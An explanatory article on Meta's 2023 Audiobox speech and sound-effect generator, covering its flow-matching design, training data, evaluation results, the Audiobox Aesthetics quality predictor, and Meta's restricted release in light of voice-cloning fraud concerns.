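# Meta's Audiobox: a speech and sound generator under restricted release

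## What was Audiobox, and how did one model produce both speech and sound effects?

Audiobox was an AI model that generated speech, sound effects such as a dog's bark, and soundscapes such as a river with birdsong. FAIR (Fundamental AI Research), Meta's AI research laboratory, built it in 2023. Users could steer it with a written description, a recording, or both. Meta's announcement, *Audiobox* (2023), introduced it on 30 November as the successor to Voicebox, a speech model from earlier that year. The research paper and a public demo followed on 11 December.

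### Speech without descriptions, sound without words

Speech generators of the time imitated a short recording, in some systems only three seconds long, which the user supplied along with the text to speak. The model read the text in the style of the recording, which covers everything except the words, including the voice, mood, room and background noise. Researchers call this task zero-shot text-to-speech because the model can imitate a speaker who was absent from its training data. The copies were good, but users had little control over the style. As Vyas, Shi and colleagues observed in *Audiobox* (2023), the research paper on Meta's model, users couldn't ask in words for a happy young man in an auditorium and had to find a recording of one instead. They also couldn't keep a voice and change the room around it.

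Sound-effect generators had the opposite problem. They accepted a description, for example of birds and dripping water, but not a transcript. Given "a person speaking", they often produced a speech-like mumble. The captions in their training data were rarely more detailed than that, so requesting a particular accent or a hoarse voice had little effect.

Several groups were working on this gap in the same months, and Vyas and colleagues described the limitations of each attempt. VoiceLDM added a transcript to a sound generator, but it always produced ten-second clips, and its text encoder captured only coarse facts about voices. PromptTTS 2 accepted descriptions of speech, all derived from four attributes with 54 possible combinations. AudioLDM 2 used one design for speech, music and sound, but its developers trained separate models for speech and for the rest. According to *UniFlow-Audio*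 (2025), single models for many audio tasks have since become a common research approach.

### What Audiobox took from Voicebox

Most of Audiobox's method came from Voicebox, a model that Le, Vyas and colleagues (2023) trained on 60,000 hours of English audiobooks. They used a single training task, infilling, in which the model had to produce a blanked-out stretch of a recording from the surrounding audio and the complete transcript.

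The model can do many jobs by filling gaps in audio. To imitate a speaker, the system puts a three-second recording before an empty stretch, joins the recording's transcript to the text to be spoken, and has the model fill the gap. Audio tends to keep one style within a recording, so the new speech takes on the style of the old. To remove a cough or change a word, the user blanks out only that moment, and the model can use the audio on both sides of the gap. This method doesn't require labels for the speaker or the emotion, so the researchers could train on far more speech than the tens or hundreds of hours that were then usual.

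Audiobox kept infilling and added descriptions, non-speech sound and much more varied training data. It also had two different ways of using a recording. With a context prompt, the model continued the recording's whole style, room and noise included. With a voice prompt, it took only the speaker's voice and left the rest to the description. The inputs determined the task:

| What the user supplied | What the model produced |
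|---|---|
| Transcript and context prompt | Speech that copied the recording's whole style |
| Transcript and description | Speech in a new voice that fitted the description |
| Transcript, description and voice prompt | The recorded speaker's voice with a new mood or setting (restyling) |
| Description alone | A sound effect or soundscape |
| Description and surrounding audio | A missing stretch of sound, such as a bark inserted into rain (infilling) |

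The model could also work from a transcript alone, in which case each run gave a different voice.

### From noise to audio

Audiobox generated sound in a compressed form, using a system called Encodec that Défossez, Copet and colleagues (2022) presented in *High Fidelity Neural Audio Compression*. Encodec has an encoder, which turns audio into a short list of numbers for each instant; a quantiser, which rounds those numbers to entries in a fixed table; and a decoder, which rebuilds the sound. At a sampling rate of 24 kHz, it reduces 24,000 samples a second to 75 steps a second. Audiobox worked with the unrounded numbers. Voicebox had used spectrograms, which chart the energy at each pitch over time, and a separate network to turn them back into sound. That network worked poorly for music and sound effects, so a model for all audio needed a different method.

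To generate these features, Audiobox used flow matching, a training method from Lipman, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Flow Matching for Generative Modeling*. The idea is to learn a direction of travel from random noise to real data. Take a piece of noise x₀, a real example x₁, and a time t between 0 (all noise) and 1 (all data). The point on the way between them, and the velocity along that way, are:

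xₜ = (1 − (1 − σ)t) · x₀ + t · x₁

v = x₁ − (1 − σ) · x₀

Here σ is a constant, 0.00001, small enough to ignore in this example. Suppose the audio is a single number, the noise is −1 and the real value is 3. Halfway along, at t = ½, the point is ½ · (−1) + ½ · 3 = 1. The velocity is 3 − (−1) = 4. In training, the network receives the point 1 and the time ½, and has to output 4. The loss is the squared error, so an answer of 3.5 would give a loss of 0.25. Training repeats this over many pairs of noise and data, both of which are long lists of numbers.

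Generation runs the same process forwards, but the endpoint isn't known in advance. A routine called a solver starts from new noise, gets a velocity from the network, takes a small step at that velocity, and repeats. If the velocity stays at 4, four steps of 0.25 time units each move the value from −1 to 0, 1, 2 and then 3.

In real data, the same noise could lead to many different recordings. If the values 3 and −5 were equally common, the two velocities from −1 would be 4 and −4, and the network's best answer at the start would be their average, 0. The position indicates which value is more likely only as t grows. Lipman and colleagues proved that training on individual pairs, each with its own straight path, steers the network towards exactly this average velocity. The resulting path can bend even though every training path was straight, so a solver needs several steps to follow it. Giving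 Audiobox a transcript and a description also leaves far fewer plausible recordings.

### Learning from unlabelled audio

Because labelled audio is scarce, Meta first trained the model on unlabelled audio. Public collections of captioned audio typically hold fewer than 1,000 hours, and Meta had about 150 hours of captioned sound effects to train on.

The training method came from SpeechFlow, a model that Liu, Le and colleagues (2023) described in *Generative Pre-training for Speech with Flow Matching*. They took 60,000 hours of speech without transcripts, masked most of each clip, and used flow matching to train a network to fill in the missing audio. This was much like Voicebox's training, except that Voicebox also used transcripts. They then trained the network more briefly on labelled examples to adapt it to specific tasks, such as cleaning up noisy speech or reading text aloud.

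Meta extended this to all audio. The pre-training set held over 160,000 hours of speech, 20,000 hours of music and 6,000 hours of other sounds. The speech was mostly English and included audiobooks, podcasts, conversations and outdoor recordings, with speakers from more than 150 countries. The network was a Transformer, the architecture behind most language models, with 330 million parameters. In nine out of ten training cases, it received a clip with 70 to 100 per cent of the frames masked, and in the tenth it received no audio context.

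To fill such gaps, the model had to learn how sounds unfold, such as a clock that ticks at fixed intervals or a train that grows louder as it approaches (both examples are from Vyas and colleagues). After this stage the model had learned what natural audio sounds like, so the labelled data only had to connect words with sounds. The approach seems to have worked as intended for sound effects. In Meta's comparison, pre-training reduced a standard measure of distance from real recordings by about a fifth.

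### Adding transcripts and descriptions

One Audiobox network could generate both speech and sound effects in large part because it handled transcripts and descriptions differently. Each letter of a transcript belongs to a particular moment of speech, while a description such as "recorded outdoors" applies to the whole clip.

A separate alignment program matched each frame of the training audio to a character in the transcript, and the network received that character along with the frame. Meta kept capitals and punctuation because they give clues about emphasis. At generation time there was no audio to align, so a smaller network, the duration model, estimated how long each character should last. An existing text encoder called T5 turned the description into vectors, and the network could use all of them at every moment through a mechanism called cross-attention. A sound effect has no transcript,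 so Meta filled the transcript input with placeholder markers, one for each second of audio, to give the network the same form of input with or without speech.

Meta's later work abandoned the explicit timing. Chen, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment-Free Text-Audiobox for Voice Dubbing and Full-Duplex Dialogue Synthesis*, kept flow matching and infilling but dropped the duration model, the alignment program and Encodec. They argued that alignment errors can seriously degrade results on noisy or conversational speech, and that simple duration models limit expressiveness. Their network had 3 billion parameters, about ten times as many as Audiobox, so its results do not isolate how much the timing step had harmed performance.

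Fine-tuning, the training on labelled data, had two stages and used about 100,000 hours of transcribed English speech and the 6,000 hours of sound. The first stage used every available caption, regardless of quality. Because there was much more speech than sound, Meta repeated the sound clips until the ratio of speech to sound was about three to one. It planned 600,000 updates for this stage but stopped at 350,000, when the model no longer improved. The second stage used only about 2,310 hours of data with better labels.

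During training Meta also withheld inputs at random, leaving out the voice prompt half the time and the description 30 per cent of the time, and it varied the context prompt. This trained the model on every combination in the table above. Meta chose the probabilities to favour generating speech from descriptions, because pre-training had already covered much of the copying.

### Where the descriptions came from

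No large set of detailed speech descriptions existed in 2023, so Meta had to make one. It labeled each recording for up to eight attributes: age, gender, audio quality, pitch, speaking rate, accent, emotion and environment. Some labels came with the datasets, and others came from classifiers or simple measurements. For example, speech below 9.2 characters a second counted as slow, and speech above 20.8 as fast. The 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, Meta's language model, then turned the labels into sentences. To vary the phrasing, the researchers had it write as different characters, so the same labels could produce a formal paragraph or the terse "Young man is angry. Audio is okay, small place."

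Meta's researchers also altered some recordings of clean speech to sound as if they had been made in particular spaces, using measurements of how those spaces echo. They sometimes added background noise too, and they had the captions rewritten to match the changes. This gave the model many examples of speech paired with descriptions of a place.

Captions made from labels cannot contain more information than the labels do, so Meta paid people to listen to 500 hours of speech and write captions for it. Annotators first had to label a set of known examples with more than 73 per cent accuracy. Meta then used a language model to grade their captions from 1 to 5, and removed anyone who averaged below 3. The remaining captions mention things that no label covered. One describes a young woman with a slightly muffled voice in a city street, with passing cars and a dog that barks at the end. A unified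 model has to learn from captions like this, which describe speech and sound effects in the same recording. But the 500 hours made up only half a per cent of the transcribed speech. For everything else, the model depended on the eight labels and their accuracy.

### Separating a voice from its surroundings

Restyling posed another problem. If a model is given a recording of a calm speaker in a small room and has to produce more of the same, the task doesn't require it to separate the voice from the room.

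Meta solved this through its choice of training examples. For each recording the model had to reproduce, the researchers chose a voice prompt from the same speaker that differed in emotion, surroundings or speaking rate, then added random echo and noise to the prompt. The voice was then almost the only thing the two recordings reliably shared, so the model could reduce its error by copying the voice but would increase it by copying the room as well. The model took the other qualities of the recording from the description.

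Tests suggest that the model did use the voice prompt in this way. Even a detailed description does not specify an individual voice. In tests where the prompt differed from the target in emotion or speaking style, adding it at least doubled the measured likeness to the speaker, and the speech still matched the description.

### One request, step by step

Suppose a user records a sentence at a desk, types a new sentence as the transcript, and adds the description "in a cathedral". In Meta's test set-up, the model processed the request as follows.

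1. Encodec turned the recording into features, and a small three-layer network condensed these into vectors that represented the voice. T5 did the same for the description.
2. The duration model read the transcript and the description and estimated how long each character should last. Meta averaged five such estimates, because single ones sometimes gave unnatural rhythm. It also added up to three seconds without speech at either end, to leave room for sounds from the setting.
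3. The context input stayed empty. Had the desk recording gone in there, the model would have continued the sound of the desk as well.
4. The solver started from random noise of the right length. In 32 steps it moved the noise towards speech, and it evaluated the velocity twice in each step, so 64 times in all.
5. Each evaluation took two passes through the network, one with the user's inputs and one without them. The solver used 1.75 times the first result minus 0.75 times the second, which exaggerates whatever difference the inputs make. Researchers call this classifier-free guidance.
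6. Encodec's decoder turned the finished features into sound.
7. Meta repeated the process to get eight candidates, and a separate model that scores how well audio fits a text chose the best one.

The result should be the user's voice with a cathedral's echo. Generating each candidate took 128 passes through the network, and the whole sentence took over 1,000.

### Fewer steps

Meta was interested in Bespoke Solvers because they let a model generate its output in fewer steps. *Bespoke Solvers for Generative Flow Models* (Shaul, Perez and colleagues, 2023) introduced the technique. An ordinary solver works the same way for every model, whereas a Bespoke Solver has a few dozen adjustable numbers that its developers fit to one trained model. These numbers stretch or compress time and rescale the half-finished output, so that a handful of large steps stays close to the path that many small steps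 would have followed. Fitting the solver does not change the model, and it took Shaul and colleagues roughly 1 per cent of the computing time used to train the model.

With a Bespoke Solver, the speech version of Audiobox needed 8 velocity evaluations instead of about 280, and its scores for voice likeness and word accuracy stayed almost the same. Meta advertised a speed-up of more than 25 times, which is fair relative to the slow, high-precision solver that needed about 280 evaluations. But Meta's usual solver for this task needed only 32, so the practical gain was closer to fourfold. The published comparison also covers only zero-shot text-to-speech, so it doesn't show whether eight evaluations would have been enough for the cathedral request or for a thunderstorm.

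### Limits of the training data

Audiobox generated speech in English. Its pre-training data included some speech in other languages, but all the transcribed speech used for fine-tuning was English. It covered fewer languages than Voicebox, which had a version for six. Vyas and colleagues chose an alignment program that could handle many languages so that they could add more later. The 2026 successor from Chen and colleagues added Spanish.

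The other limit is the lack of detail in captions, which more unlabelled audio would not fix. The training data may well have contained both chihuahuas and labradors, but the caption was probably "a dog barking" in both cases. Asked for a chihuahua, the model could at best produce some dog, and only if the text encoder placed "chihuahua" close to "dog". It might have been able to generate the right bark, since pre-training covered such recordings, and still have had no way to connect that bark with the word. The same applies to regional accents. Better captions are hard to get because most people cannot tell a dog's breed by ear, and annotators often disagree about a speaker's age or mood. Giving the model a recording as an example avoids the problem because nobody has to name the sound.

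## How good was its audio, and how did Meta measure quality?

In Meta's tests of late 2023, Audiobox copied voices and generated sound effects better than the rival systems tested. The best-known figures, however, come from two specialised versions built on the same pre-trained network. Meta then trained Audiobox Speech only to read transcripts in the style of a recording, and Audiobox Sound only to generate sound from descriptions. The unified Audiobox did both jobs, but somewhat less accurately.

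### Copying a voice

Vyas and colleagues gave each speech model a three-second recording and a new text to read. To measure how similar the output was to the recording, they used a separate network to turn each into a vector representing how it sounds. The score was the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, so 1 would mean that they point the same way. To count word errors, they transcribed the output with Whisper, a speech recogniser, and compared the transcript with the text.

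On LibriSpeech, a set of audiobook recordings, Audiobox Speech scored 0.745 for similarity, compared with 0.710 for UniAudio, another general audio model from 2023, and 0.696 for Voicebox. These scores compare the output with a recording that has been compressed and reconstructed. Against the original recording, Audiobox Speech scored 0.734 and Voicebox 0.674. The lead over Voicebox grew to between 0.096 and 0.156 on four harder datasets, which included conversations, expressive speech and a wide range of accents. Voicebox was trained only on audiobooks, so Audiobox Speech's more varied training data should have helped on these datasets.

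Voicebox still made fewer word errors than Audiobox Speech on LibriSpeech, 2.6 per cent against 3.2, though Vyas and colleagues caution that small gaps of this kind can come from the speech recogniser. Across all five datasets, Audiobox Speech made fewer errors, 4.0 per cent against 6.1 for Voicebox.

The similarity score also depends on which three seconds the model receives. Many recordings end in silence, and Meta's researchers trimmed that silence so that the prompt contained speech. With the same model, trimming raised the score on Common Voice, a collection of sentences read by volunteers, from 0.508 to 0.607, but it added only 0.014 on LibriSpeech.

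Listeners rated Audiobox Speech 3.88 out of 5 for style on LibriSpeech and Voicebox 2.85, a much clearer gap than in the automatic scores. For quality, they rated the models 4.11 and 3.70. Listeners were instructed to compare the speaker, the room and the background noise, and to disregard emotion. The style score is therefore weak evidence of whether Audiobox Speech copied a speaker's mood, although Meta counted mood as part of the style.

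| Measure | Specialised version | Unified Audiobox | Earlier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voice similarity, five datasets | 0.642 | 0.656 | 0.531 (Voicebox) |
| Word errors, five datasets | 4.0% | 4.8% | 6.1% (Voicebox) |
| Word errors, LibriSpeech | 3.2% | 4.8% | 2.6% (Voicebox) |
| Distance from real sound (lower is better) | 0.77 | 1.10 | 1.57 (TANGO) |
| Listeners' rating of sound quality | 3.43 | 3.19 | 3.10 (TANGO) |

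The unified model copied voices slightly better but made more errors with words. Most of the extra errors came from LibriSpeech and from Switchboard, a set of conversations, where its error rate was 12.6 per cent, compared with 9.1 per cent.

### Sound effects

The distance in the table is the Fréchet Audio Distance (FAD), which compares a set of generated clips with a set of real ones. A network turns every clip into a vector. The measure then compares the average vectors of the two sets, μ, and their covariances, Σ, which describe how the vectors spread around the average:

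FAD = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

If each vector were a single number, this would reduce to the squared difference between the averages plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. If the real clips had an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, and the generated clips had 6 and 1, the distance would be 1 + 1 = 2. The measure doesn't depend on which clip belongs to which description, so a model could swap its outputs for "rain" and "a barking dog" and keep the same score.

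Audiobox Sound had a FAD of 0.77 on AudioCaps, a standard set of captioned clips, compared with 1.57 for TANGO, a strong sound generator of the time. Researchers have since lost some confidence in FAD. *The AudioMOS Challenge 2025* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that FAD varies with the number of clips and the choice of network, and correlates poorly with human perception. *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (2026) reports that it also correlates poorly with listeners' preferences in music.

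Listeners agreed with the measure in this case. Five people rated each of 100 clips, and Audiobox Sound averaged 3.43 for quality and 4.09 for fit with the description, against 3.10 and 3.51 for TANGO. Real recordings got 3.36 and 3.86. These scores don't show that the generated clips were more realistic than the recordings, because the margins of error overlap and raters were told to give lower marks for background noise, which real recordings often contain.

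Audiobox Sound also generated 32 clips for each description, and Meta used a model called CLAP to choose the best one. CLAP consists of an audio network and a text network, trained so that a clip and its caption get similar vectors. Meta then reported CLAP similarity as one of its scores, so the same model selected and scored the clips. Selection raised that score from 0.60 to 0.71. Real recordings scored only 0.49 with their own captions, which suggests that high scores partly reflect CLAP's biases.

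The selection did improve the audio, since FAD, which does not use CLAP, fell from 0.91 to 0.78. Even without selection, the score of 0.91 was well ahead of TANGO's. The selection required generating 32 times as much audio for each clip.

### Matching speech to a description

CLAP was of little use for judging whether speech matched a description, because the captions in its training data were too coarse to teach it accents or emotions. Vyas and colleagues built a replacement, Joint-CLAP, using an audio network designed for speech and training data that included 2,000 hours of captioned speech. Given a description, Joint-CLAP ranked the right speech clip in its top ten 22 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent for CLAP.

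Meta's researchers also had listeners rate how well the output of six Audiobox models matched its descriptions. Joint-CLAP's scores had a correlation of 0.727 with the listeners' ratings, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The older model, CLAP, had a correlation of only 0.028. The test included only Audiobox models, and Joint-CLAP was trained on some of the same captions as Audiobox, so it may have favoured Audiobox over competitors.

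Meta used Joint-CLAP both to pick the best of eight outputs and to score the result, so the listeners' ratings are the better evidence here too. On 1,946 varied recordings with descriptions, listeners gave Audiobox 3.74 for how well its audio matched the text, compared with 2.90 for VoiceLDM and 3.66 for the real recordings.

Restyling was harder. Meta tested it on Expresso, a set of expressive speech, using a voice prompt from the same speaker in a different emotion or speaking style. The voice prompt raised speaker similarity from 0.181 to 0.377, close to the 0.395 for two real recordings of the same speaker, which is itself low because people sound different when they whisper than when they speak normally. Word errors rose from 4.5 to 7.7 per cent. On a second set, with varied accents and added noise, word errors hardly changed (2.6 to 2.8 per cent), but the similarity of 0.344 was further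 from the 0.526 of real speech.

### Accents and gender

Vyas and colleagues also tested whether the model copied some groups' voices less well than others. They took 20 recordings from each of 64 accents, half from men and half from women, and paired each recording with 20 transcripts. That gave 400 outputs per accent and 12,800 per gender. Word errors stayed around 1.5 per cent, and every group's average voice similarity fell within one standard deviation of the overall average. They concluded that the groups did not differ significantly.

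The test rules out a large disadvantage, but a small, consistent one for a single accent would have passed. The margin of one standard deviation is generous because it reflects how much individual outputs vary, and an average over 400 outputs varies far less. The test also covered only voices copied from recordings, not accents that users requested in words.

### Audiobox Aesthetics: four scores instead of one

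In Meta's 2023 listening tests, the guide for sound clips had listeners give each clip one score covering naturalness, noise and recording quality. A noisy street recording is completely natural, so listeners had to decide for themselves how much the noise should count. Meta's researchers later tried to fix this weakness.

Tjandra, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Meta Audiobox Aesthetics*, argued that a single opinion score is too coarse because it mixes technical quality with personal taste, and a low score does not show what went wrong. Listeners also judge a clip relative to the others in the same test. Most automatic predictors cover only one kind of audio, so their scores for speech and music are not comparable. On 7 February 2025, Tjandra and colleagues released an alternative, a model that predicts four separate ratings from 1 to 10 for any clip. The sample scores below come from the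 software's PyPI download page, *audiobox-aesthetics*.

| Axis | What it rates | Sample score |
|---|---|---|
| Production quality (PQ) | Clarity, balance, and freedom from noise and distortion | 7.220 |
| Production complexity (PC) | How many sound elements the clip combines | 2.148 |
| Content enjoyment (CE) | Emotional effect, skill, originality and personal liking | 5.146 |
| Content usefulness (CU) | How likely a video creator would be to use the clip | 5.779 |

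The sample describes a fairly clean recording with very few elements, perhaps one person talking, which an average listener would find moderately enjoyable and useful. The low complexity score reflects the number of elements, not the quality, so a solo piano piece should score low and a symphony high.

To train the predictor, Meta had people rate about 97,000 clips, totalling some 500 hours and split evenly between speech, music and other sound. Three people rated each clip. Meta equalised the volume and mixed the types of audio together so that a 7 would mean the same for a song as for a voice. It accepted 158 raters, all of whose scores for quality and complexity had a correlation above 0.7 with experts' scores. It did not test raters on enjoyment and usefulness because those are matters of taste. In the released ratings, for example, all ten raters of one audiobook clip gave it a 1 for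 complexity, but their scores for usefulness ranged from 6 to 10.

The predictor uses the design of WavLM, a 12-layer network for speech. It averages the network's output over layers and time into one vector, and a small network for each axis turns that vector into a score. It splits longer clips into pieces of up to ten seconds and averages their scores, weighted by length. A 25-second clip with scores of 8, 7 and 5 for its three pieces would get 0.4 · 8 + 0.4 · 7 + 0.2 · 5 = 7.

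The predictor converts all audio to one channel at 16 kHz, which removes stereo and everything above 8 kHz, although the rating guide asked people to consider both stereo placement and crisp high frequencies. It also scores audio in ten-second pieces, so it cannot assess whether a song develops well over three minutes.

### How well the predictor worked in Meta's tests

On a standard set of English speech, most of it synthetic, the enjoyment score correlated at 0.775 with listeners' overall ratings. Two established speech predictors, SQUIM and DNSMOS, reached 0.708 and 0.612. A newer one, UTMOSv2, reached 0.916, but its training data had included the test set. On Chinese speech that was not in its training data, UTMOSv2 fell to 0.634, while Meta's enjoyment score reached 0.767.

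The predictor did less well on generated sound and music. For sound effects, PAM, an earlier general-purpose predictor, had a correlation of 0.650 with overall ratings, compared with 0.464 for Meta's best axis. For music, the figures were 0.581 and 0.528. Tjandra and colleagues suggest that the reason is that they trained their model only on real recordings. On real recordings, it far outperformed the older predictors, but that test used Meta's own four axes, which the older predictors weren't trained to predict.

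The four axes also overlap. For real speech, the enjoyment predictor estimated usefulness slightly better (0.886) than the usefulness predictor did (0.876). Complexity was the only axis clearly independent of the others.

### Using the scores to train better generators

Developers can use such a predictor to remove bad recordings from training data. Tjandra and colleagues compared this with keeping every recording and adding its quality score to its description, so that users could later request high quality in the prompt. They trained generators similar to Audiobox Sound both ways.

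Listeners preferred the results of both filtering and labelling to those of the untreated data, though for sound effects the gain from filtering was small or uncertain. Discarding half of the speech data raised word errors from 2.95 to 5.06 per cent, while with quality labels they stayed below 3 per cent. In direct comparisons, listeners clearly preferred the labelled versions to the filtered ones for speech and music. For sound effects, labelling was 4.5 points behind the stricter filter, but the margin of error was about 9 points, so that comparison was undecided, although Tjandra and colleagues write that labelling won every comparison with filtering.

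Other researchers have used the predictor to choose among finished clips, as Meta had done with CLAP. In *SCORE*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2025) had a sound generator make several candidates and kept the one the predictor rated highest for production quality, which raised that score from 5.73 to 6.32. A separate measure of how well the sound matched its description fell from 90.1 to 89.5 per cent. The drop is within the normal variation between runs, so it is weak evidence of harm, but the match did not improve. Combining the quality score with CLAP improved both scores.

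### Independent tests

Unlike Audiobox itself, the predictor is publicly available. Meta published it with ratings of 2,950 real clips, but without the much larger set of ratings used to train it. Most of the model is under a CC-BY 4.0 licence, which permits any use with attribution.

The 2025 AudioMOS Challenge, which Meta staff helped to organise, used the predictor as its baseline. Ten teams tried to predict the four ratings for 3,060 generated clips of speech, sound and music. Huang and colleagues report that Meta's model placed ninth for production quality and enjoyment, seventh for complexity and tenth for usefulness. Most teams had trained only on the small public set. Its clips had ten ratings each instead of three, so careful labels may have mattered more than the number of clips. *The T12 System for AudioMOS Challenge 2025* (2025) describes one entry that combined a modified version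 of Meta's predictor with a second model.

Later studies compared the predictor with listeners' general judgements. *Do Music Generative Models Understand Musical Qualities?* (Li, Liu and Wang, 2026) did this with five collections of rated music, and *CoTTAGE* (Lin, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) did it with sound effects. The table shows how closely the enjoyment score followed human ratings of individual clips.

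| What people rated | Correlation | Tested by |
|---|---|---|
| English speech | 0.78 | Tjandra and colleagues |
| Chinese speech | 0.77 | Tjandra and colleagues |
| Music, MusicEval | 0.62 | Li and colleagues |
| Full songs, SongEval | 0.57 | Li and colleagues |
| Sound effects, PAM | 0.46 | Tjandra and colleagues |
| Music, AIME | 0.41 | Li and colleagues |
| Sound effects, Clotho | 0.32 | Lin and colleagues |
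| Music, Music Arena | 0.24 | Li and colleagues |
| Music, MusicPref | 0.04 | Li and colleagues |

The two lowest results probably make the score look worse than it is, because people in MusicPref and Music Arena only chose between two clips, and each clip appeared in a single contest. Li and colleagues therefore had to estimate each clip's rating largely from how often its generator won overall. Still, a correlation of 0.04 makes the score useless for predicting those ratings. Lin and colleagues collected over 10,000 new sets of ratings for two further sets of sound effects, and no axis had a correlation above 0.34. *AudioEval* (2025) likewise found that the score agreed with listeners much less than a predictor trained on AudioEval's own data did.

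For speech, the more serious problem is that the scores miss some errors. For *Beyond Naturalness* (2026), Bamgbose, Shah and colleagues used two commercial speech generators to make 860 test utterances, many with deliberate errors such as stress on the wrong syllable or a euphoric voice for a sentence about a dog's death. Three linguists labelled the results. The four quality predictors tested, including Meta's, did not reliably detect the full range of errors, and neither did four language models that can process audio. The experiment also shows how far control over speech has advanced since 2023. One of the generators, Cartesia's Sonic-3, accepts phonetic spellings and emotion labels directly.

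Developers have still used the predictor to compare generators. *DreamAudio* (2025) used two of its axes to rate sound effects, alongside a listening test. *StepAudio 3 Music Technical Report* (2026) covers a model that turns lyrics into complete songs with vocals, which Audiobox never attempted. On 339 prompts, the model scored 8.39 for production quality, 8.01 for usefulness and 7.71 for enjoyment, ahead of competitors including Suno V5.5. Given the results for music above, these scores are better evidence that the songs are cleanly produced than that people would choose to hear them.

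Lin and colleagues' alternative, CoTTAGE, is a language model that first explains what is wrong with a sound and then gives it a score. Its scores had a correlation with overall quality of 0.61 on the PAM sound set and 0.56 on Clotho, compared with 0.46 and 0.49 for the best of Meta's axes.

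## Who was allowed to use Audiobox, and how was the release received?

Meta let the public try Audiobox on a website but gave the model itself only to researchers it selected. It had restricted Voicebox more tightly six months earlier, and it released its language models much more freely.

### Voicebox, the model Meta kept

When Meta announced Voicebox in June 2023, it explained how the model worked but did not release the model or its code, citing the risk of misuse. Voicebox could imitate a speaker from a two-second recording. According to Laptop Mag's *You can’t use Meta‘s Voicebox AI*, Meta's researchers still saw a potential for harm even though they had built what they called a highly effective classifier for telling its output from real speech. A classifier helps journalists and platforms check suspicious clips, but not someone who answers the phone and hears a faked voice of a relative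 in trouble.

Criminals were already making such calls. Biometric Update's *Meta declines to make voice tool public* describes a January 2023 scam in which they convinced an Arizona mother that they had kidnapped her daughter, whose voice they had imitated. An Australian journalist had also used a clone of his own voice to get into his account at Centrelink, the country's welfare service, and a British security researcher had done the same with a bank account. These demonstrations showed that a clone could get past the voice authentication that some institutions rely on. None of these people can have used Voicebox, since Meta never released it. The cases support Meta's caution, but they also show that many other voice-cloning tools remained in use when Meta withheld its own.

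Laptop Mag congratulated Meta on the decision. The Stack, a technology news site, pointed out that Meta had made it despite Mark Zuckerberg's commitment to open-source AI. In February 2023 Meta had released LLaMA, a group of language models, under a non-commercial research licence. But The Stack also called the potential for fraud colossal, giving the example of a criminal using a chief executive's cloned voice to give orders to an employee.

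### A public demo and a private model

Meta gave Audiobox a partial release. The demo opened on 11 December 2023, eleven days after the announcement. Visitors could record about a sentence of their own speech, type new text, and hear it in their own voice. They could also describe a voice they wanted, restyle a recording, edit audio, or generate sound effects. Anyone adding a voice had to read a changing prompt aloud, and Meta watermarked everything the demo produced. The terms prohibited commercial use.

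In Meta's announcement, Vyas and colleagues separately offered the model itself, under a research-only licence, to a limited number of researchers and institutions. Meta would select them by hand from those with a track record in speech research. The stated aims were to advance the field and to find a diverse set of partners for work on responsible AI. The entry requirement suited the first aim better than the second, because people who study fraud or election interference often have no background in speech technology but may be best placed to say how criminals would use a voice generator.

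Meta also invited researchers to apply for grants to study Audiobox's safety. This programme seems to have started after the demo, because on 11 December a spokesperson was still saying that Meta would "soon" invite applications.

According to a notice at the top of Meta's announcement, the demo is no longer available as of February 2026, so it was online for at most 26 months. Meta gave no reason there and referred readers to its general research site. The notice covers only the demo, so it is unclear whether the selected institutions could keep using the model.

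### Why the demo excluded Illinois and Texas

People in Illinois and Texas could not use the demo. VentureBeat, a technology news site, attributed this to state laws prohibiting the kind of audio collection the demo involved, but that overstates at least the Illinois law.

The Illinois law is the Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008. It regulates "biometric identifiers", which include voiceprints, fingerprints, eye scans, and scans of the hand or face, according to the definition on the Illinois General Assembly's website. A company must get a person's informed written consent before collecting them, and it must have a written policy on the data it holds. Companies fear the law because individuals can sue for damages without proving that they suffered any harm, according to ConductAtlas' overview, *Biometric Information Privacy Act*. A mistake in the consent procedure for a free demo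 open to anyone with a microphone could therefore have produced a very large number of claims.

Meta may also have worried about the form of consent. The act now accepts an electronic signature, but the Illinois General Assembly dates the current wording to August 2024, eight months after the demo opened. In December 2023, Meta could be less sure that a click on a web page would count as written consent. Whether Audiobox made voiceprints in the legal sense is also debatable, because its numerical representation of a speaker seems close to one but was meant to imitate people, not identify them. Meta avoided having to argue the point in court by excluding Illinois.

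Texas has its own biometric privacy law. ConductAtlas holds that no other American law of this type combines protections as strong as Illinois's with a right for individuals to sue, so Meta faced a different kind of risk in Texas. Engadget's *Google's Ask Photos feature isn't available in Texas and Illinois* reports that Google also treated the two states alike, withholding an AI photo feature from both. Google did not say why, and the most likely explanation in the press was two privacy settlements.

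Excluding the two states protected Meta from claims by its own users, because these laws concern what a company does with the voices it collects. The exclusion did not stop a user in Ohio from copying the voice of someone in Chicago. To guard against impersonation, Meta relied on the voice check, the watermark and its control over who received the model.

### First impressions

The journalists who tried the demo found the cloning convincing. VentureBeat's reporter played his clone to his wife and child without telling them what it was, and concluded that it was "eerily similar" to his voice, though not identical. He also asked for the sound of barking dogs and could not tell the two results from real barking. These were single trials by one person, but they fit Meta's listening tests.

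A writer for Social Media Today, a trade news site, had much the same experience and liked it less. The writer called the cloning "freaky", said that the voice "definitely sounded like me", and doubted that the world was ready for it, given the upcoming elections. The writer also did not think that terms and conditions were much of a safeguard, but ended the article by suggesting that readers call their partner and play the clone to see whether it fools them. The suggestion was meant as fun, but phone scams work in much the same way. The voice check would not have stopped one, because it applied when someone added a voice, and after that the user had an audio file that they could play to anyone.

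VentureBeat paid more attention to Meta's decision to keep the model closed. Its reporter contrasted Audiobox with Llama 2, which Meta had released openly earlier in 2023, and asked the company about the difference. The spokesperson described the plan for selected researchers and safety grants but didn't explain why speech called for a different policy. Meta had been clearer about this in its earlier statement on Voicebox. A language model can also help a fraudster, but a voice generator can copy a particular person, who has no say in its release.

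### An incomplete answer about training data

VentureBeat also asked where the training recordings came from. The spokesperson answered that Meta had used "publicly available and licensed datasets" but did not name them. The research paper describes the broad types of audio but does not fully identify the sources.

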